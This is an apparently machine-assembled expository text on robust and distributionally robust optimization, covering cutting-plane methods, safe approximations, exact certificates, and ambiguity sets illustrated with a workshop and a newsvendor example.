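Mutapcic and Boyd's general method builds a list of scenarios, starting with the best guess. A solver finds the best decision for the scenarios on the list, and a second calculation finds the worst scenario in the whole set for that decision. If the decision violates a constraint in that scenario, the method adds the scenario to the list and repeats. Otherwise it stops. When the constraints are linear, each new scenario cuts a slice off the set of allowed decisions along a plane, which is why the method is called a cutting-plane method.

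Suppose customers have ordered 10 units of each product from the workshop, and the cost is the number of units it fails to deliver. The workshop has 100 hours, and Γ = 2. On the best guess it can make everything, so the first plan is (10, 10, 10) with a cost of 0. In the worst scenario, the coefficients are (2, 4, 5) and this plan requires 110 hours. With that scenario added to the list, the solver finds the plan (10, 10, 8), which leaves two units undelivered. The new plan needs 82 hours on the best guess and at most 18 more in the worst case, and the multipliers z = 8 and p = (0, 2, 0) prove the 18-hour bound. The total is therefore never more than the 100 hours available, so the method stops after two rounds.

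The first round already gives a lower and an upper bound on the best worst-case cost. The best cost for the scenarios on the list is 0, and no plan that is safe for the whole set can cost less, because it must also be safe for those scenarios. The workshop can get an upper bound by mixing the current, unsafe plan with one that is certainly safe. Making nothing leaves 100 hours to spare, while the current plan is 10 hours over. A mix with weight 10/110 on making nothing therefore needs at most the 100 hours available. It produces 9.09 units of each product and leaves 2.73 undelivered, so the best worst-case cost is between 0 and 2.73.

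This repair works whenever the constraints are convex in the decision and a strictly safe decision is available. But it requires knowing exactly how far the current plan can exceed the limit. The table shows what remains valid if the search for the worst scenario is only approximate.

| Number available in each round | What it bounds if the search is exact | If the search can miss the worst scenario |
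|---|---|---|
| Best cost for the listed scenarios | Lower bound on the best worst-case cost | Still valid |
| Largest violation found for the current plan | The plan's true largest violation | May be too low |
| Cost of the repaired plan | Upper bound on the best worst-case cost | Not valid, because the repaired plan may be unsafe |

If the workshop checked only scenarios in which one product takes longer than expected, it would find none above 100 hours and would accept (10, 10, 10) in the first round. Mutapcic and Boyd warn about stopping too early in this way, and suggest that a search with adjustable effort use the maximum for the final check. If the solver has not finished the problem with the listed scenarios, the lower bound must be the one it has proven, not the cost of the best plan found so far.

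Proving that a plan is safe is different from proving that no other plan has a better worst case. The multipliers z = 8 and p = (0, 2, 0) show that the plan (10, 10, 8) never exceeds 100 hours, but they don't show that the workshop must leave two units undelivered. The scenario (2, 4, 5) proves this because making everything would then take 110 hours and each undelivered unit saves at most 5, so every safe plan leaves at least two units undelivered. Someone who only needs a guarantee that the plan is safe can ignore this second proof.

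In Mutapcic and Boyd's experiments, the method typically needed about ten rounds to find a good solution. The antenna design took 20. The upper limit in their convergence proof is much larger and grows exponentially with the number of decision variables. Starting each round from the previous solution kept the total optimization effort to three or four times that of the nominal problem, not counting the searches for the worst scenario.

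Neither the cutting-plane method nor the duality reformulation is always faster. *Reformulation versus cutting-planes for robust optimization* (Dunning, Lubin and Bertsimas, 2015) compared them on a large collection of problems. The reformulation was better for linear programs with ellipsoidal uncertainty sets. Neither method was consistently better when the sets were flat-sided or when some decisions had to be whole numbers. Running both at once and stopping when the first finished took between 50% and 75% of the time either method needed alone.

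### When the worst case is hard to find

The adversary's problem is easy when the set is convex and the cost is concave in the uncertain data, as linear costs are. Every local maximum is then a global maximum, so a local search can find the worst case. If the cost is convex instead, its maximum lies at an extreme point of the set, and there may be too many to check. A box with 50 uncertain parameters has 2⁵⁰ corners, or about 10¹⁵.

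A few structures avoid this difficulty. If the cost is convex and the set is the convex hull of a short list of points, checking those points is enough. If the set is a box and the cost always rises or always falls with each parameter, the worst corner is obvious. For many other combinations of cost and set, the problem is NP-hard. *Robust Convex Optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 1998) works out which robust problems are tractable when the uncertain data lie in an ellipsoid or an intersection of ellipsoids.

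| Type of constraint | One ellipsoid | Intersection of ellipsoids |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Conic quadratic program | Conic quadratic program |
| Convex quadratic | Semidefinite program | NP-hard in general |
| Conic quadratic | Semidefinite program, under minor restrictions | NP-hard in general |
| Semidefinite | NP-hard in general | NP-hard in general |

A counterexample is always short, because a single scenario is enough to show that a decision is unsafe. But most computer scientists believe that when the adversary's problem is NP-hard, some safe decisions have no short proof of safety.

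Later decisions can also make the worst case hard to find. If a manager solves a linear program to choose a response after seeing the data, the worst-case cost is the maximum over scenarios of the minimum cost over responses. Duality turns the inner minimum into a maximum, but the combined problem contains products of scenario variables and dual variables, which are neither convex nor concave. Problems of this type are NP-hard in general.

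Whole-number responses are harder still, because duality no longer gives their exact cost. Suppose the workshop keeps the plan (10, 10, 10) and can rent an extra machine for whole days of 8 hours each. With Γ = 2, it may be 10 hours short and would then have to rent for two days. In a linear model that allows fractions of a day, 1.25 days is enough, so the multipliers for that model would certify a rental cost that is too low. A fixed rule, such as always renting for two days, gives a valid bound, although it may cost more than necessary.

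### Safe approximations

When the exact worst case is too hard to compute, the analyst can replace the adversary's problem with an easier one whose maximum is at least as high. This is a safe approximation because it may overstate the worst-case cost but never understates it. Enlarging the set and replacing the cost with a function that is never below it are both safe. Allowing fractions of a rental day was not safe, because it gave extra options to the manager instead of the adversary. Using only a sample of scenarios is also unsafe, because it takes options away from the adversary.

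A safe approximation can fail to certify a safe decision because it may overstate the worst-case cost. An analyst can bound the overstatement by comparing the approximation's upper bound with the cost of the worst scenario found by a search, since the true maximum lies between them. In *An exact method for a class of robust nonlinear optimization problems*, Bertsimas, de Moor and colleagues (2024) close this gap by repeatedly dividing the uncertainty set. Their method applies to costs that are sums of terms, each the product of a linear and a concave function of the uncertain data.

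For example, suppose the cost is z₁z₂, where z₁ and z₂ are nonnegative and add up to at most 1. A search finds a cost of 0.25 at z₁ = z₂ = 0.5. To get an upper bound, we replace the product z₁z₂ with a new variable u and the square z₁² with w. Multiplying the constraint 1 − z₁ − z₂ ≥ 0 by z₁ gives u ≤ z₁ − w, and w is nonnegative, so u is at most z₁. In the same way, u is at most z₂. The smaller of z₁ and z₂ cannot exceed 0.5, so the cost is at most 0.5, which is twice the true maximum.

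The next step is to divide the set at z₁ = 0.5. On one side, 0.5 − z₁ is nonnegative, and multiplying this constraint by itself gives w ≥ z₁ − 0.25. Together with u ≤ z₁ − w, this proves that u ≤ 0.25. The same argument works on the other side, so the upper bound now equals the cost the search found. Larger problems can need many divisions, and the method always divides the part with the highest upper bound next. If the analyst runs out of time, the highest bound among the remaining parts is still a valid certificate.

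Bertsimas and colleagues used this procedure to find the worst scenario in the cutting-plane method. They solved problems that previous methods could only approximate, including a linear program with errors in both the data and the decision. They also solved a two-stage problem about stocking a network of locations.

### Tangent lines for a large portfolio

*Certified High-Dimensional Wasserstein Robust Portfolio Optimization* (Hsieh and Gan, August 2026) gives an approximation for a problem with an extremely large number of scenarios. An investor divides money among n assets to maximize the expected logarithm of wealth growth. The data are N past observations of the assets' returns. The ambiguity set contains every distribution within a certain distance of the data, where the distance is the smallest average change in returns that turns one distribution into the other.

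Duality works here too. Let w be the portfolio, U the logarithmic utility, x̂_j the jth observation and ε the radius of the set. For any multiplier λ ≥ 0, the worst expected utility is at least

−λε + (1/N) Σ_j min over x of [U(w·x) + λ‖x − x̂_j‖].

The multiplier λ is the adversary's penalty for each unit of distance, just as z was the penalty for using the budget in the workshop. We still have to find the minimum for each observation. Hsieh and Gan assume that each return lies in a known range, that the investor cannot bet against an asset, and that distance is the sum of the absolute changes in returns. In the worst case, each return then either stays at its observed value or falls to its lower limit. This gives 2ⁿ combinations for each observation and up to N·2ⁿ constraints, which is about 4 × 10¹⁴⁴ for 20 observations and 476 assets.

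To avoid listing them, Hsieh and Gan replace the utility function with the lowest of several tangent lines. The utility function is concave, so its tangents never fall below it and the approximation never underestimates the true utility. If the tangents touch the curve at points no more than Δ apart, and the curve's slope changes at a rate of at most L, the error is at most LΔ²/8. For portfolio returns between −15% and +15%, five evenly spaced tangents keep the error below η = 0.001. Since each tangent is linear, duality turns the problem into a linear program of polynomial size. With 20 observations and 476 assets, the program has 2,877 variables.

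Tangents overstate the investor's utility, so the linear program's optimal value V can be higher than the chosen portfolio's true worst expected utility. The error is at most η in every scenario, and therefore also in any average or worst case. The chosen portfolio's worst expected utility is therefore guaranteed to be at least V − η. No other portfolio can guarantee more than V, so switching to an alternative can raise the guarantee by at most η.

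In a test with 11 assets, the linear program took 0.009 seconds on average, compared with 3.7 seconds for listing all the combinations. The largest error was 0.00014. Hsieh and Gan then generated problems with 10 to 1,000 assets and compared their method with an exact cutting-plane method. At 1,000 assets, their method took a median of 0.13 seconds and the cutting-plane method took 4.6 seconds. The largest error at any size was 0.00023.

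The exact method also handled 1,000 assets without listing all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations. The adversary does the most damage per unit of distance by lowering the return of the asset with the largest weight, so once the assets are sorted by weight, the method only needs to check n + 1 combinations for each observation. At this size, the tangent method takes 0.13 seconds and the exact method takes 4.6 seconds, but the difference hardly matters to an investor who rebalances once a month.

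The tolerance deserves more attention than the speed. The market data are daily returns, so an error of 0.001 in daily growth adds up to 0.25 in a year of 252 trading days, the difference between a portfolio that keeps its value and one that grows by 29%. Even the largest error in the experiments would amount to about 6% a year. Greater accuracy takes little computation. For the same range of returns, 41 tangents reduce the guaranteed error to 0.00001 a day, or about 0.25% a year, and the linear program with 476 assets would have about 20,000 variables.

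Hsieh and Gan also simulated monthly rebalancing of 475 stocks and a risk-free asset from 2021 to 2025. With a radius of 0.01, the robust portfolio gained 364%, compared with 518% for the portfolio that was optimal for the previous month's data. The robust portfolio was less volatile, and its Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, was 1.11, compared with 0.95. An equal-weight portfolio gained 83%, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.63. The robust portfolio kept its advantage in Sharpe ratio after trading costs of up to 0.3%.

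These results are weak evidence about future returns. The simulation included only stocks with complete price records for the whole period, so it left out companies that disappeared during it. The best radius was known only afterwards. The simulation also took the permitted range of returns from the highest and lowest returns in the previous month. If a stock fell further than any had in that month, the true distribution could lie outside the ambiguity set, in which case the certificate would not apply.

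### Rounding errors and exact checks

Solvers normally use a limited number of digits and accept small violations, typically of about one millionth. In the workshop with Γ = 1, a solver might return z = 9.9999999 instead of 10. The multipliers then fail the condition, so strictly speaking they don't prove the bound. Rounding z to a nearby fraction and recomputing each p_j exactly as the amount by which s_j exceeds z, if any, repairs them. The repaired bound is exactly 100 if z is rounded to 10, but 100.0000001, just above the limit, if z stays at 9.9999999. Solving the problem with a slightly lower limit leaves room for such errors.

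Researchers use the same approach in other fields. *Linear programming certificates for dimension bounds of hyperbolic Coxeter polytopes* (2026) is a geometry paper whose results depend on large linear programs. For some results, a numerical solver finds the multipliers by solving a dual program with 3,324 variables and 2,488 rows. Software then converts the multipliers to fractions and checks every row in exact arithmetic. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) uses the approach to prove that a neural network's output stays within a bound for every input in a set. It also shows how to shorten a certificate, since the number of nonzero multipliers needed depends on the number of variables, not the number of constraints.

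If the fractions fail the check, the solver can try again with more digits. *Verified Linear Programming via Tolerance-Aware Precision Boosting* (2026) proves that the simplex algorithm, a standard method for linear programs, takes the same steps as in exact arithmetic if it has enough digits and suitable tolerances. No computer has checked this proof, but each answer comes with a certificate that the user can check exactly.

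When some variables must be whole numbers, multipliers are usually not enough, and the certificate needs two more rules. The first is rounding. If 2y₁ + 2y₂ ≤ 3 and both variables are whole numbers, then y₁ + y₂ is at most 1.5 and therefore at most 1. The second is splitting into cases. A bound that holds both when y₁ ≤ 1 and when y₁ ≥ 2 holds for every whole number y₁. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (2025) describes a widely used solver that can record all such steps in a file for a separate program to check. Writing and checking the file takes no longer than solving the problem. One of the checkers has been formally verified in HOL4, a system in which a computer checks every step of a proof, so users do not have to trust the solver's much larger code.

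An exact check covers only the model in the file. If a modeller leaves out a constraint on the workshop's machines or types a swing of 1 as 0.1, the multipliers will correctly prove a bound for the wrong problem. The geometry paper guards against some of these errors with a separate run that regenerates all the matrices and compares the files byte for byte. Reformulating a model by hand or by computer can introduce similar errors, and most certificates for problems with whole-number variables cover only conclusions about a single model. *RPX* (2026) introduces certificates for the relation between two versions of a model, including how to convert a solution of one into a solution of the other.

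## Choosing which probability distributions to guard against

A certificate that bounds an average cost holds if the true distribution lies in an ambiguity set, rather than if the true parameter values lie in an uncertainty set. Distributions are harder to picture than ranges of numbers, and two ambiguity sets that look equally cautious can guard against quite different mistakes.

Suppose a shop has recorded demands of 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120 on five days and must order stock before it learns the next day's demand. Each unit of unmet demand costs 4 and each unsold unit costs 1. This is Scarf's newsvendor problem. An order of 110 would have cost 30, 20, 10, 0 and 40 on the five days, an average of 20. Every order from 110 to 120 has this same average, which is the lowest possible. The nominal distribution gives each of the five demands a probability of 0.2, and the shop wants to know how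 high the expected cost could be if that distribution is wrong.

### Sets defined by moments

Scarf's set contains every distribution with a given mean μ and variance σ², which are 100 and 200 for the five demands. To bound the expected cost over this set, the analyst looks for numbers λ₀, λ₁ and λ₂ such that

λ₀ + λ₁D + λ₂D² ≥ ℓ(D) for every possible demand D,

where ℓ(D) is the cost of the order. The expected value of the left side is λ₀ + λ₁μ + λ₂(μ² + σ²) for every distribution in the set, so the expected cost cannot exceed this number. The λs are dual multipliers. The best ones describe a quadratic curve that never falls below the cost curve and has the lowest possible expected value.

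For an order of 110, that curve is 110 − D + 5(D − 110 + s)²/(4s), where s = √300 ≈ 17.3. It touches the cost curve at demands of 92.7 and 127.3, and its expected value is 28.3. A distribution with probability 0.79 on 92.7 and 0.21 on 127.3 has the required mean and variance, and its expected cost is also 28.3, so the bound is exact. The best order for this set, 110.6, lowers the bound by only 0.02.

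The worst distribution depends on how much the shop orders. If it orders 120, the distribution's two demand values become 95.5 and 144.5. So, as Kuhn and colleagues point out, the analyst cannot choose one pessimistic distribution at the start and solve an ordinary stochastic problem with it.

The mean and variance are usually estimates too. In 2010, Delage and Ye proposed a set with a tolerance for each. If μ̂ and σ̂² are the estimates, the true mean m must satisfy (m − μ̂)²/σ̂² ≤ γ₁, and the expected value of (D − μ̂)² must be at most γ₂σ̂². With several uncertain quantities, the first condition describes an ellipsoid around the estimated mean and the second limits the spread in every direction. In the example, γ₁ = 0.08 lets the mean differ from 100 by up to 4, and γ₂ = 1.5 lets the mean squared deviation from 100 reach 300. The certified cost of ordering 110 rises from 28.3 to 35.7. Nearly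 all of the increase comes from the extra spread, since the cost is already 35 with γ₂ = 1.5 and no tolerance for the mean.

Very different distributions can share the same mean and variance, so a set defined only by those two values will still include implausible distributions however much data is collected. If the shop recorded a million demands with a mean of 100 and a variance of 200, Scarf's certificate would still be 28.3, even if the records showed a smooth curve with a single peak. Constraining higher moments as well would exclude more distributions, but it makes the worst-case problem NP-hard in general.

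### Balls that reweight the data

Another approach starts from a reference distribution, usually the data, and includes every distribution within some distance of it. Unlike Scarf's set, such a ball can shrink to a single distribution as data accumulate. Divergences measure distance by how much the probabilities change. If the reference probabilities are p̂_i and the new ones are p_i, the chi-squared divergence is

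Σ (p_i − p̂_i)²/p̂_i.

In a ball of size 0.5 around the five demands, the squared changes in the probabilities add up to at most 0.1. The worst distribution changes each probability in proportion to how far its cost is from the average. The costs of 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 then have probabilities 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and the expected cost is 30.

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality proves that no distribution in the ball does more damage. The expected cost can exceed the nominal average by at most the square root of the ball's size times the variance of the costs, which is √(0.5 × 200) = 10. This formula is exact until it would make some probability negative, which happens here for any size above 0.5. A more general dual formula works for all sizes and for other divergences. Write the divergence as Σ p̂_i φ(p_i/p̂_i), where φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0, and let φ*(t) be the highest value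 of st − φ(s) over all s ≥ 0. For a ball of size r, the worst expected cost is at most

λ₀ + λr + λ Σ p̂_i φ*((ℓ_i − λ₀)/λ)

for any λ₀ and any λ > 0, and the best multipliers make this exact. For chi-squared, φ(s) = (s − 1)² and φ*(t) is (t/2 + 1)² − 1, or −1 if t is below −2. With λ₀ = 20 and λ = 10, the formula gives 30 again.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is Σ p_i log(p_i/p̂_i). Its dual formula simplifies to the lowest value of

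λr + λ log Σ p̂_i exp(ℓ_i/λ)

over λ > 0. For small changes, the KL divergence is about half the chi-squared divergence, so a KL radius of 0.25 is comparable to a chi-squared size of 0.5. It certifies a cost of 29.7, with λ = 18.3. The worst distribution multiplies each probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the cost, which gives 0.05, 0.09, 0.15, 0.26 and 0.45.

These balls help the shop choose among the orders that tie for the lowest average cost on the data. An order of about 115 has the lowest chi-squared certificate, 27.1, because its costs vary less from day to day than those of 110 or 120.

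However, neither ball contains any distribution with a demand the shop has not seen. Even in an enormous ball, the worst distribution puts all its probability on 120, so the certificate for ordering 110 never exceeds 40, although a single demand of 200 would cost 360. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn (2015), in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric*, add that if the true distribution is continuous, a KL ball around the data contains it with probability zero. This is because a continuous distribution gives no probability to any exact value, while every distribution in the ball puts all its probability on the observed values. The certified number may still exceed the true expected cost, but guaranteeing this requires a separate statistical argument, because the true distribution is not in the ball.

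One remedy is to centre the ball on a smooth distribution fitted to the data. For example, a KL ball of radius 0.25 around a normal distribution with mean 100 and variance 200 contains the normal distribution with mean 110 and the same variance. The certificate then depends on how well the normal curve fits, especially at high demands, where the shop has no data.

Some divergences do allow unseen values. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Suppose demand can be as high as 200 and the radius is 0.1. The worst distribution moves a probability of 0.1 from a demand of 110, where the cost is zero, to 200, so the expected cost is 20 + 0.1 × 360 = 56. But Kuhn and colleagues note that most papers on total variation use a restricted ball, which contains only distributions on values that the reference distribution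 allows. The highest possible cost is then 40, and the certificate is 20 + 0.1 × 40 = 24. Anyone reading "total variation, radius 0.1" in a report needs to know which ball the analyst used.

### Balls that move the data

The Wasserstein distance, which Hsieh and Gan used in their portfolio problem, depends on how far probability has to move. The type-1 distance between P and P̂ is the lowest expected value of |D − D̂| over all joint distributions in which D has distribution P and D̂ has distribution P̂. A ball of radius 5 allows all five demands to be 5 units higher, or the demand of 120 to become 145 while the others stay the same. The worst distribution from the chi-squared ball is 4 units from the data, so it also lies in this ball.

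The dual formula is the lowest value of

λr + (1/N) Σ_i max over D of [ℓ(D) − λ|D − D̂_i|]

over λ ≥ 0, where D̂_i is the ith of N observations. As in the portfolio problem, λ is a price for each unit of movement. At an order of 110, the cost rises by at most 4 for each unit that demand moves. If λ is 4, no movement is worth its price, so every maximum is at the observed demand and the bound is 20 + 4 × 5 = 40. If λ is lower and demand has no upper limit, the maximum is infinite. The certificate is therefore 40. Kuhn and colleagues prove the general result: when the cost is convex and the uncertain values are unrestricted, the worst expected cost is the nominal average plus the radius times the cost's steepest slope.

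Several distributions reach the worst case in this example. Moving the demand of 120 to 145 gives an expected cost of 40, and so does moving 1% of the total probability from 120 to 620. For most cost functions, moving a small probability a long way raises the expected cost more. If the shop orders 130, which would have covered every recorded demand, the average cost on the data is 30 and the certificate is 50. Moving 120 to 145 then gives only 40, because the first 10 units of movement use up the surplus, while moving 1% of the probability to 620 gives 49.5. Moving smaller probabilities to still larger demands brings the expected cost closer to 50, but no distribution reaches it.

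A shop that has never sold more than 120 units may not want a certificate that depends on a 1% chance of selling 620. Li and Mao (2022), in *A General Wasserstein Framework for Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization*, warn that type-1 balls can be too conservative because they can contain distributions far more dispersed than the data.

The certificate also doesn't help the shop choose an order. The steepest slope is 4 for every order, so the ball adds 20 to each order's average cost, and the best orders are still those from 110 to 120. A radius of 50 would add 200 instead of 20, and the best orders would be the same.

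A limit on demand makes the choice matter. If the shop knows that demand cannot exceed 130, the certificate for ordering 110 is still 40, because moving probability up to 130 uses the whole radius at a cost of 4 per unit. But the best orders are now 122 to 126, with a certified cost of 31, because a demand of 130 would leave the shop only 4 to 8 units short.

The analyst can also measure movement in two other ways. The type-2 distance is the square root of the average squared movement, which gives long moves more weight. The type-∞ distance is the farthest that any part of the probability moves, so with a radius of 5 every demand stays within 5 units of an observed one. The table compares all of these sets.

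| Ambiguity set | Certified cost of ordering 110 | Best order | Its certified cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data alone (no protection) | 20 | 110 to 120 | 20 |
| Mean 100 and variance 200 | 28.3 | 110.6 | 28.3 |
| Chi-squared ball, size 0.5 | 30 | about 115 | 27.1 |
| KL ball, radius 0.25 | 29.7 | about 114 | 26.8 |
| Type-1 Wasserstein ball, radius 5 | 40 | 110 to 120 | 40 |
| The same, with demand at most 130 | 40 | 122 to 126 | 31 |
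| Type-2 Wasserstein ball, radius 5 | 33.2 | about 114 to 124 | 30 |
| Type-∞ Wasserstein ball, radius 5 | 31 | 113 to 123 | 28 |

A lower certified cost does not make a set better, because shrinking any ball lowers the cost it certifies but also makes the certificate cover fewer distributions. The sizes of the chi-squared, KL and Wasserstein balls are in different units, so they can't be compared directly. Even among the Wasserstein balls, which all have radius 5, those of higher type contain fewer distributions. Li and Mao point out that balls of type 2 and above exclude distributions with infinite variance, which matters for an investor who fears rare but enormous losses. They propose distances between type 1 and type ∞, such as one that averages only the longest moves.

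Wasserstein balls were once considered hard to compute with, because the available methods searched for the worst distribution directly and could miss it. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn showed that a finite convex program gives the exact worst case when the cost is the maximum of finitely many concave functions. A linear program is enough if those functions are linear, as they are for the shop, if linear inequalities describe the possible values, and if distance is the sum of the absolute changes or the largest of them.

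The worst distribution in a Wasserstein ball around n observations can be concentrated on at most n + 1 points, even when the true distribution is known to be continuous. *Sinkhorn Ambiguity Sets for Distributionally Robust Control* (Cescon, Martin and Ferrari-Trecate, 2026) avoids this by using a distance with an added penalty. The penalty is ε times the KL divergence between the plan for moving probability and a plan that sends it to places drawn at random from a chosen reference distribution. Distributions in the set put probability only where the reference does, and if the reference is continuous, so is the worst case. In the dual formula, a smooth average over the reference replaces the maximum over D. The set lies inside the Wasserstein set of the same radius and shrinks as ε grows, until it contains only the reference distribution, or nothing if the reference is too far from the data.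 The bound is therefore lower, but it depends more on the analyst's choice of reference.

### Regularization

Statisticians often add a penalty to a model's average error to keep the model from fitting noise in its data. This is called regularization, and many worst-case formulas have the same form. The chi-squared ball adds a penalty based on the variance of the costs, and the type-1 Wasserstein ball adds one based on the steepest slope of the cost function.

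The shop's slope is the same for every order, but in other problems it depends on the decision. Suppose a linear model predicts y as w·x from a list of features x, with weights w, and we want to keep the absolute error |y − w·x| small. If the features may be wrong but y is exact, the error changes by at most ‖w‖ for each unit of movement in x, so the worst expected error is the average error plus r‖w‖. If distance is the largest change in any feature, ‖w‖ is the sum of the absolute weights, which is the penalty in the lasso, a standard method for fitting models with few nonzero weights. People usually set the penalty's multiplier, here r, by trial and error, but it is also how far the data could move without breaking the guarantee.

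A portfolio's loss is linear in the returns, so its penalty is also r‖w‖, where w now lists the share of money in each asset. For the usual measures of distance, this penalty is smallest when all the shares are equal. Kuhn and colleagues report a result by Pflug, Pichler and Wozabal that the best portfolio approaches an equal split as the radius grows. An investor who completely distrusts the data should therefore divide the money evenly, whereas the shop with unlimited demand should not change its order.

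The worst expected cost over the type-∞ ball is the average cost after each observation has been moved to the point within the radius where its cost is highest. Adversarial training, which trains neural networks on deliberately altered inputs, minimizes the same quantity.

### Risk measures

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost in the worst fraction β of cases. For an order of 110 and β = 0.4, the worst 40% of days are the two that cost 40 and 30, so the CVaR is 35. CVaR is also the highest expected cost over all distributions that give no day more than 1/β = 2.5 times its nominal probability, which here means at most 0.5. The worst of these distributions puts 0.5 on each of the two costliest days, which again gives an expected cost of 35. The dual formula for CVaR is the minimum of τ + E[max(ℓ − τ, 0)]/β over all numbers τ, and here τ = 30 gives the minimum, 35.

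CVaR is a coherent risk measure, a class that Artzner, Delbaen, Eber and Heath defined in 1999. For any measure in this class, adding a fixed amount to every cost adds the same amount to the risk, and doubling every cost doubles the risk. A decision that costs at least as much as another in every case is at least as risky, and the risk of a weighted average of two decisions' costs is never more than the same weighted average of their risks. Under a mild continuity condition, every coherent risk measure is a worst-case expectation over some set of distributions.

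Two people with different concerns can therefore make identical choices. One manager trusts the five recorded demands but cares mostly about bad days. Another cares only about the average but thinks the recorded probabilities could be too low by a factor of 2.5. Both calculate 35 for an order of 110 and rank all other orders the same way. But for the first manager, 35 is the cost of bad days if the data are right, so it includes no protection against errors in the data.

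A manager with both concerns needs the worst-case CVaR over an ambiguity set. For the type-1 Wasserstein ball, Kuhn and colleagues show that this adds the radius times the steepest slope, divided by β, to the original CVaR. Here that gives 35 + 5 × 4/0.4 = 85. Moving the demand of 120 to 145 produces this value, because that day then costs 140 and the average of 140 and 30 is 85.

### The case for the worst distribution

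In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described two urns, one with 50 red and 50 blue balls and the other with red and blue balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever color they are betting on. No single probability explains this preference, because red and blue cannot both have a probability below one half in the second urn. A set of probabilities can explain it if people judge each bet by its worst case. For example, if the share of red balls in the second urn could be anywhere from 40% to 60%, a bet on either color has a worst-case probability of winning of 0.4, compared with 0.5 for the first urn.

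Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave this behaviour a formal basis in 1989 with their theory of maxmin expected utility. Standard theory assumes that a preference between two options survives when both are mixed with the same third option, but they require this only when the third option's outcome is certain. They also assume that someone who is indifferent between two options never objects to tossing a coin to choose between them. With the second urn, for example, tossing a coin to decide whether to bet on red or blue gives an even chance of winning, whatever the urn contains. These two assumptions, together with more routine ones, imply that a person ranks options by their lowest expected utility over some set of distributions. When outcomes are measured as costs, the same rule is to minimize the highest expected cost.

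The theorem describes a consistent way to choose, but its set of distributions is subjective. The assumptions don't guarantee that the set contains the true distribution, so the theorem cannot support a certificate's condition. Evidence that people behave this way cannot support it either. Kuhn and colleagues cite studies of brain activity, hormones and genes, and experiments in which rhesus macaques avoided gambles with unknown odds. These show that the attitude is common, but not that it is right.

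Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought a related idea from control engineering into economics. Their decision maker has one model, regards it as an approximation, and wants a policy that also works if the model is somewhat wrong. In one version, an imaginary adversary may choose any distribution P but pays a penalty of λ for each unit of KL divergence from the model P̂. The decision maker minimizes

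max over P of {E_P[ℓ] − λ KL(P, P̂)} = λ log E_P̂[exp(ℓ/λ)].

With λ = 18.3, this is 25.1 for an order of 110, so the expected cost under any distribution P is at most 25.1 plus 18.3 times its divergence from the data. For a divergence of 0.25, the bound is 29.7, the same as for the KL ball of that radius. The formula also covers larger divergences, with a bound that rises gradually, whereas the ball gives no guarantee for distributions outside it. But the formula still gives no finite bound for distributions that include demands other than the five recorded ones, because their divergence from the data is infinite.

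### The Bayesian objection

A Bayesian would assign a probability to each candidate distribution, average the candidates using these probabilities, and choose the decision with the lowest expected loss under the resulting distribution. On this view, the worst-case rule discards information, because a barely plausible distribution just inside the set can determine the decision while a similar one just outside has no effect.

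The waste can be large. Suppose one plan costs 20 under every distribution in the set, and another costs 10 under all but one, where it costs 21. The worst-case rule chooses the first plan, which saves 1 under that one distribution but costs 10 more under every other. A Bayesian would choose the first plan only if they gave the exceptional distribution a probability above 10/11, or about 91%.

Bayesians can also object that the worst distribution makes no sense as a belief, because a belief about tomorrow's demand should not depend on how much stock the shop has ordered. When the order is 110, the worst distribution in the chi-squared ball gives a demand of 110 zero probability because that demand would cost the shop nothing. If the shop orders 115 instead, the most likely demand in the worst distribution changes from 120 to 80.

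Defenders of the worst-case rule can accept this. They use the worst distribution to prove that the bound cannot be lower, and nobody has to believe that demand follows it. They can also question whether the Bayesian alternative is available, since a prior over all possible distributions of demand is hard to specify, and people with different priors will calculate different expected costs from the same five numbers. Everyone who accepts the same set of distributions gets the same worst-case bound. Choosing the set also takes judgment, but that judgment is cruder and easier for other people to examine, because it requires deciding only which distributions are possible, not how probable each one is.

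The reply is weaker when the first plan wins by 1 and loses by 10. Shrinking the set to exclude the exceptional distribution would fix that example, but an analyst who shrinks sets until the answer looks sensible is using something like a prior without stating it. It is more honest to state the prior and derive the set from it. Gupta did this in 2019. As Kuhn and colleagues describe the result, a ball based on the reversed KL divergence, with a suitable radius, is the smallest convex set that gives a particular Bayesian guarantee.

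A different objection is that when decisions take place in stages, guarding against the worst case can lead a player to abandon an earlier plan. Iyengar's urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red, 15 to 45 are blue and the rest are green. A player holds a bet that pays 100 if the ball drawn is red, and may exchange it for a certain 45 after hearing that the ball is not green. Before the draw, keeping the bet is worth 33.3 for every mixture, while planning to exchange it is worth only 22.5 in the worst case, because with 15 blue balls the offer comes only half the time. The player therefore plans to keep the bet. After the player hears that the ball is not green, the worst case is 45 blue balls. Red then has a probability of 0.4, so the bet is worth 40 and the player exchanges it for 45.

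Someone who starts with a single prior and updates it by Bayes' rule never reverses a plan in this way. A worst-case planner can avoid the reversal by committing to the original plan or by using a rectangular set, though the latter makes the guarantee more pessimistic. A shop that places one order and then waits does not face this problem.

Much of the dispute is about how to choose a decision, and a certificate can be useful without settling that dispute. A Bayesian manager could use a prior to choose an order of 115 and still report that its expected cost is at most 27.1 for every distribution in the chi-squared ball. A supplier or lender who rejects the manager's prior could check that bound and decide separately whether the ball is large enough.

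## Setting the size of the set from data

Whether a ball around the data is large enough depends on how many observations the analyst has and where they came from. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn state what a data-driven certificate should guarantee. Let x̂ be the decision and Ĵ the certified cost, both computed from N independent observations of the true distribution P. For a chosen β, such as 0.05, the guarantee is

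Prob{ E_P[ℓ(x̂, Z)] ≤ Ĵ } ≥ 1 − β.

The expectation inside the braces is the out-of-sample cost, the average cost of x̂ over new cases. The probability on the left is the certificate's reliability, taken over random draws of the data. If 1,000 shops face the same distribution of demand, each computes its order and certificate from the demands it has recorded, and β is 0.05, we should expect at most about 50 of them to have a true expected cost above their certificate.

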